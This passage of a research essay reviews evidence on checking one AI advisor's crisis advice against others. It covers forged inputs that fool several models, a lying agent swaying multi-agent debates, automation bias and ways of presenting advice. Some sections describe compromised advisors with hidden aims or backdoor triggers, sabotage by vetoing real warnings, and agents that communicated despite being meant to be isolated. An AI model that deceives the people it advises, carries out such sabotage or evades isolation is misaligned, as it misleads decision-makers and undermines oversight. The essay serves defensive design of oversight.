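### Inputs that mislead several models

An attacker who can alter the evidence may not need to tamper with any of the models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4, were shown a picture of a person beside an altered version of it, and all concluded that the two pictures showed different people. To someone checking one model's answer against the others, this agreement would have looked like strong confirmation.

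When the researchers asked directly, the same models could identify the manipulated picture from the visible noise the alteration left, but they had not used that clue when comparing the faces. Staff might therefore catch some forgeries by asking every advisor, as a separate question, whether the evidence is genuine. A more careful forgery might leave no such traces.

Written documents can also mislead several models. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents designed to make an AI system fail in ways less obvious than refusing to answer. Documents written to defeat one small open model worked on GPT-4.1 mini 67% of the time and on Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% of the time. If both figures cover the same documents, at least 38% of them worked on both models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more resistant, so the choice of second advisor matters. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better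 or worse.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that whether an attack on one model also works on another depends on what the attack exploits. Models with similar training tend to respond to an input in similar ways, so a misleading input can work on many of them. They may still represent that input differently inside, so an attack on one model's internal representation usually fails on another. A second model is therefore a better defence against an attacker who has studied the first model's inner workings than against one who forges convincing inputs.

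### One dishonest member in a group

A government might let its advisors discuss the evidence, hoping that the honest ones would expose a dishonest one. Early results gave this approach some support. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), faulty agents reduced a group's performance by 5.5% to 23.7%, depending on how the group was organised. Groups in which one agent oversaw two others that worked together lost the least. When agents could challenge one another and an inspector was added, groups recovered from up to 96% of the errors.

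Newer experiments with a persistent liar found much larger losses. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents different parts of a story about where someone had moved an object. Without a liar, most of the agents reached the right answer in 72.5% of trials. When one agent lied about what it had seen, most of the honest agents reached the right answer in only 14.2%. About half of the failures ended in agreement on the false location and half in no agreement. Groups running on Grok 4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied, so accuracy without a liar was a poor guide to how well a group would resist one.

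The liar in that experiment had seen the object's final move, which makes it comparable to the one sensor with a clear view of a launch. Removing the liar partway through didn't solve the problem, because honest agents kept repeating its story. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the false location but no more likely to find the true one. Similarly, a second advisor that has only the first one's report might stop a leader from acting on a lie, but it couldn't supply the missing fact.

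In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), Huang, Zou and colleagues had ten AI agents discuss factual questions over 16 rounds. When none of them lied, 0.6% of the agents ended with a particular false answer. When one liar kept repeating that answer, 44.8% of the honest agents adopted it, and with three liars 60.5% did. Initial accuracy offered little protection. Two of the models answered the same 85% of the questions correctly at the start, but one abandoned a quarter of those answers and the other abandoned four fifths.

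A smaller version of the experiment, with one liar and one honest agent, is the most relevant to a two-advisor rule. The honest agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. Honest agents in the group of ten did so 39.3% of the time on the same questions, and the difference could be due to chance. If two advisors can talk before they vote, a compromised one may be able to persuade the other to vote with it. However, the honest agents weren't warned that anyone might lie, and all the agents in each discussion ran on the same model. Advisors from different developers might resist persuasion better if they were told to be suspicious.

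With three liars present, honest agents gave the false answer in 51.6% of private checks but openly endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages. An official reading the transcript would have seen a group that still looked doubtful, and could not have told how far the false answer had spread.

### Separate answers or discussion

The best direct comparison is Becker, Wahle and colleagues' *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Some of the agents in their groups of three had read a false passage, but none meant to deceive. With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than a majority vote on separate answers. On moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, who would otherwise have outvoted it.

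Discussion did help when two or all three agents had read the false passage, improving accuracy by up to 24 points over separate votes. A misinformed majority wins a vote, but agents who discuss the question can sometimes still reach the right answer. This recovery is unreliable. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), when most of a group began with a wrong answer, agents running on two of the stronger models corrected it only 30% to 34% of the time, and those on a weaker model 3.6% of the time. An attacker who controlled two of the three advisors would also keep arguing for the false answer, which Becker's misinformed agents had no reason to do.

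Honest advisors can also lose their independence through discussion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that debated with agents that reconsidered their answers alone. After 12 rounds of debate, three agents were equivalent to only slightly more than one independent voter, while three working alone were equivalent to about two. Shorter debates made unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 percentage points more common. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion erased up to 72% of the facts essential to understanding an issue.

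In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), however, in all four domains tested, small groups that discussed a question gave more accurate estimates than a larger pool of separate answers. The benefit vanished when every member of a group ran on the same model. None of the groups studied had a dishonest member. Discussion among varied and honest advisors may therefore be worth having, but a leader can't know in advance that they are all honest.

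Separate answers also have a serious limit. In Yan's experiment, no group had a correct majority before the agents shared what they had seen, because no agent knew enough alone. Crisis intelligence is often scattered in the same way. A sensible procedure would record each advisor's separate answer first and count only those answers towards the rule. Advisors could then confer to find evidence to check. Reversing the order wouldn't work, since Huang's agents still gave the false answer when questioned privately after the discussion.

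Instructing advisors to stay apart may not be enough. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

Warning the advisors that one of them may be compromised is easy, but it has mixed effects. In Becker's votes, a single sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy by up to 18 points. In Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer's *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents only had to agree on a common number. Warning them about hostile members reduced successful agreement from 75% to 59% of trials, although none were present. Suspicion seems to help an advisor judge evidence but makes a group slower to agree, which is a serious drawback when minutes matter.

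### What a second advisor would catch, and the veto it creates

A second advisor is most useful when an attacker wants to provoke an action and has compromised only the first advisor. The compromise could be a tampered model, a hidden aim produced by one company's training, or an intruder on a host that only one advisor uses. If the first advisor falsely reports an attack and the second reports none, the confirmation rule keeps the leader from acting. The disagreement can't show which advisor is compromised, but it gives staff a reason to investigate.

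A second AI advisor could miss anything that affects both advisors, such as a forged document, a false radar track, a corrupt analyst, a backdoor trigger that both models had learned, or a flaw that both inherited from an earlier model. Its agreement would make the leader more confident in the false advice. The leader needs a source the attacker hasn't reached, such as a new satellite image or a phone call to someone at the scene.

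A two-of-two rule also gives each advisor a veto. If each advisor independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the rule lowers the chance that an attacker can force an action from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that an attacker can block a justified response from 1% to about 2%. In practice, the chance of forcing an action would be higher than 0.01%, because a capable attacker would target the layers that both advisors share.

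Experiments suggest that blocking is the easier kind of sabotage in groups of AI agents too. When Berdoz and colleagues added hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, the honest agents mostly failed to agree before time ran out, and rarely settled on an improper number. The task had no correct answer and nothing at stake, so the results are better evidence of how easily a group stalls than of how well it resists a lie.

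A veto would also be hard to recognise as sabotage. An honest channel in the imaginary warning system misses 5% of attacks. If an advisor with a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised reports nothing during a real attack, the odds are about five to one that it made an ordinary mistake. Officials could reasonably blame a technical fault and leave the saboteur in place. Adding a third advisor prevents any one advisor from vetoing a warning alone, but only if the attacker can't control two votes at once by compromising a radar feed, cloud host or analyst that two advisors share.

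## How people use advice from one machine or several

A corroboration rule controls which advice counts, but a person still decides what to do with it. A president may follow two agreeing advisors too readily, or ignore a threat that both have correctly confirmed. People also work inside the channels that produce the advice, where an analyst may accept the AI's report without questioning it.

### Trusting machines too much or too little

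Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. It can persist even when other information contradicts the machine, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable than one's own judgment.

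Errors of commission let false alarms through because the person who should stop them accepts the machine's warning. When a compromised advisor doesn't report an attack, errors of omission let the attack go unnoticed because nobody looks for it. Algorithm aversion can block a justified response, and it is hard to distinguish from good judgment at the time. Petrov correctly rejected his computer's warning in 1983.

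In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of people rejecting correct machine output. By its account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment. The US Navy's investigation suggests that the crew may have misread the system rather than distrusted it. The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing along a commercial route, while crew members reported that it was descending.

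### Whether a second person catches the machine's errors

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

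Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well people will catch a machine's errors.

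Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000) next tested whether a second person would help. It compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. One member of each pair operated the controls, while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events or follow significantly fewer wrong instructions. Across the whole experiment, participants on average missed 1.9 of six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of six wrong instructions.

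With so few crews, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the second student had other work to do. A parallel NASA experiment with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no one working alone for comparison. Both students watched the same screen and received the same advice, which matters most for a corroboration rule because a second officer watching the same AI display does not add an independent source of information.

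### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. It was right or wrong at random.

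People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing an advisor as extensively tested raised this rate by less than two percentage points, and experience mattered more. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. Because half of the advice was correct, these figures show how much it influenced people but not how often it misled them.

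Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often. They did so in 8.5% of rounds when the advisor was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

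The researchers measured errors in the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

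Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45% would mean that people failed to follow correct advice about nine times in ten. Many of them had probably already chosen the right answer, so they had nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis includes rounds in which the person and the AI agreed.

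*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos, and reports that people were better at resisting bad AI advice than at accepting good advice. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person accepted its answer only 34% of the time. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the person kept their own answer 80% of the time.

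But even the cadets' 8% would seriously weaken a second channel. Suppose an analyst in the imaginary warning system sees the AI's report before judging the radar data, and confirms 8% of the AI's false alarms. When both reported an attack, the probability of a real one would be about 10%, compared with 90% if the channels were independent. If the analyst confirmed 18% of the false alarms, as the public's results suggest, the probability would be only about 5%.

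A survey about pictures of aircraft can't be used to estimate how often real warning officers would make this mistake. The cadets were students taking part for a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The public took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI chatbots, so military training may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The cadets also scored 77% during practice, against the public's 52%, although the adjusted comparison allows for this. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, and each participant received advice from only one source at a time.

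### When several AI advisors agree or disagree

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, worried that military users might depend too much on a single untrustworthy AI tool, which a rogue developer could poison. Adding other tools is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on how people respond when the tools agree or disagree.

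Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how 348 online workers in Japan used advice from one, three or five AI models. The participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. They recorded an answer, read the advice, and then gave a final answer. Each model was right 70% of the time. The table shows what happened with three models when a participant's first answer differed from most of the models' answers.

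| Task | Kept a correct answer against three wrong models | Kept a correct answer against two wrong models and one dissenter | Accepted a correct answer from three models | Accepted a correct answer from two models, with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to resist a wrong majority, but also much less likely to accept a correct one. In a crisis, one honest advisor that disagreed with two compromised ones could therefore help a leader avoid acting on a false alarm. But one compromised advisor that disagreed with two honest ones could make the leader doubt a real warning, even if the advice met the two-of-three rule.

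On two of the three tasks, people's final answers were more accurate with advice from three models than from one, with average accuracy on the income task rising from 71% to 74%. Advice from five models brought no further improvement. When the five split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve people's answers, and some participants said that disagreement among the models confused them. Giving the models human faces, names and a conversational style made no significant difference to accuracy.

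Disagreement is common even among good advisors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right. Yet in 61% of cases, at least two advisors disagree with the rest. In the imaginary warning system, about 14% of real attacks would go unreported by at least one of the three independent channels. Leaders who had never seen such a split might assume that the system had broken down.

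Some hesitation is reasonable, though, because the way advisors split indicates how likely the majority is to be right. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 independent advisors are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants learned which AI models to trust only when they received outside feedback on the models' accuracy. With feedback, they came to trust helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, they started with high trust and had little protection against consistently false advice. A leader in a crisis usually gets no such feedback before having to act. In one of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and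 human ones 65%.

### Advisors that share a source

Decision-makers should give less weight to the agreement of two advisors after learning that both read the same document. Researchers call the failure to do so correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models a person who makes this mistake by treating an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though the AI and the person rely on overlapping information.

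*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can make people less accurate if they treat its advice as independent of their own judgment when it is not. Suppose an analyst misreads a blurred satellite image as showing missile parts on a ship, and an AI makes the same mistake from the same image. An analyst who thinks highly of the AI will become more confident when it agrees, although it has added no evidence from another source. If the AI has a better reputation, the analyst may give the shared mistake more weight.

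Too little trust in the AI can partly offset this double counting. Bennouna examined records of people answering questions with AI help and found that they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, though the AI still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Training staff to trust AI more would probably help when the AI has information they lack. But when the AI relies on the same reports as the staff, this training could make their judgment worse unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

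Evidence on how people treat advisors that share a source is mostly indirect. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the models' unanimous advice strongly influenced people, even though all the models had learned from the same 500 cases. But the researchers didn't compare these models with independently trained ones, so the study can't show whether participants would have discounted a shared source. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people give less weight to agreement between two AI advisors when told that the advisors share a source.

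### Less time to check

Short deadlines probably make people rely more on advice, but the evidence is weak. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants had seven seconds instead of ten to identify an aircraft, and less of it was visible in the picture. They changed their answers more often than in the easier rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. Because the time limit and the picture changed together, it isn't clear how much of the increase came from time pressure.

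Tsuchiya and Baba's participants spent about 50 minutes on the study and had to show that they had read each model's explanation. A president with a few minutes might look only at whether the advisors agreed. If so, unanimous advice could be even more persuasive than in the study, and the president might give little attention to a dissenting advisor's reasons. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving people several AI advisors and varying the deadline.

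Habits formed before a crisis may matter as much as the deadline. Defense One cites research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a particular concern with compromised advisors, because years of good advice would train users not to check.

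### Sagan's warning about extra safeguards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding safeguards can make a system less safe in three ways. An extra component can itself cause the whole system to fail, as when a new guard is working with thieves. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. An organisation that feels better protected may also take greater risks.

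There is good evidence that people take less care when others share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more of both kinds of error. But the two-person crews did no worse than individuals. This supports the claim that a second checker may add very little, which is weaker than Sagan's claim that one can make a system less safe.

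Two checkers who work separately would have to be very careless to do worse than one careful checker. Suppose a careful person working alone lets through one false report in ten. Two equally careful people who must both approve a report would let through one in 100. For the pair to do worse than the one careful person, each would have to let through almost one in three. Much less carelessness would be enough if both made their mistakes on the same reports, as they might if they read the same AI summary first.

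Sagan's point about new ways to fail applies more directly to a rule for AI advice. A two-of-two rule, for example, gives each source a veto. The risk from that veto doesn't depend on anyone becoming careless, so better training wouldn't remove it.

The least tested possibility is that leaders would take greater risks. Tsuchiya and Baba found that unanimous advice made people more confident. On the income task, average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.4 on a 0-to-6 scale when three models agreed. A more confident leader might act sooner or use more force, but the participants faced no such choices. Staff might also send a leader weaker reports if they expected a second advisor to filter out the false ones. An exercise could test this by comparing the reports staff pass on with and without a confirmation rule.

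### Ways of presenting advice

The most promising method keeps the human and AI judgments separate. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's influence. Using more than 41,000 recorded human decisions, the researchers calculated that this procedure would be right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who decided after receiving the AI's advice.

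The gain came from cases when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the AI had a vote and the second person often made the same mistake. By these figures, the procedure is better overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. An AI with a good record could still sabotage a decision, but the loss might be smaller than 12 points. The AI's ordinary errors tended to occur in cases that people also found difficult, whereas sabotage might produce a false answer that an independent person could easily reject.

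A strict two-of-two rule would work differently because it has no tiebreaker. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and in those cases a strict rule would have blocked any action that either one favoured. Berger and colleagues also combined answers that people had already given, so they didn't test whether people become less careful when they know someone else can break a tie.

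If analysts record their own judgment before seeing AI advice, officials can at least see whether the advice changed it, for example when an analyst found no threat until the AI reported one. But every participant in the aircraft experiments and in Tsuchiya and Baba's study answered first, so the results can't show whether doing so reduces automation bias. Many participants still abandoned correct answers. A corroboration rule would be safer if it counted the analyst's first answer as the vote and treated any later change as a response to the AI.

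Showing the sources behind advice helps only if people look at them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. One participant said they checked a claim because "I didn't trust it". This was a correlation, so lower trust may not have caused people to check more. Still, the people most likely to follow a false summary may be the least likely to open the document behind it. Instead of relying on leaders to trace each source, staff could show them how many separate sources support the advice.

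Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a mixed record. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the advice came with explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend drawing attention to minority views and making the reasons for disagreement easier to compare. Their results support showing dissent to protect against wrong majorities, but they didn't test whether a clearer layout would stop people from rejecting correct majorities.

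In Skitka's crew experiment, neither adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions nor telling students that they must check them significantly reduced errors. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed, on average, 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the computer didn't announce. Such training might help staff question a false alarm from a compromised advisor, but it might not help them notice an attack that the advisor had failed to report. For that, they would need to check the other channel on a fixed schedule, whether or not the AI had raised an alarm.
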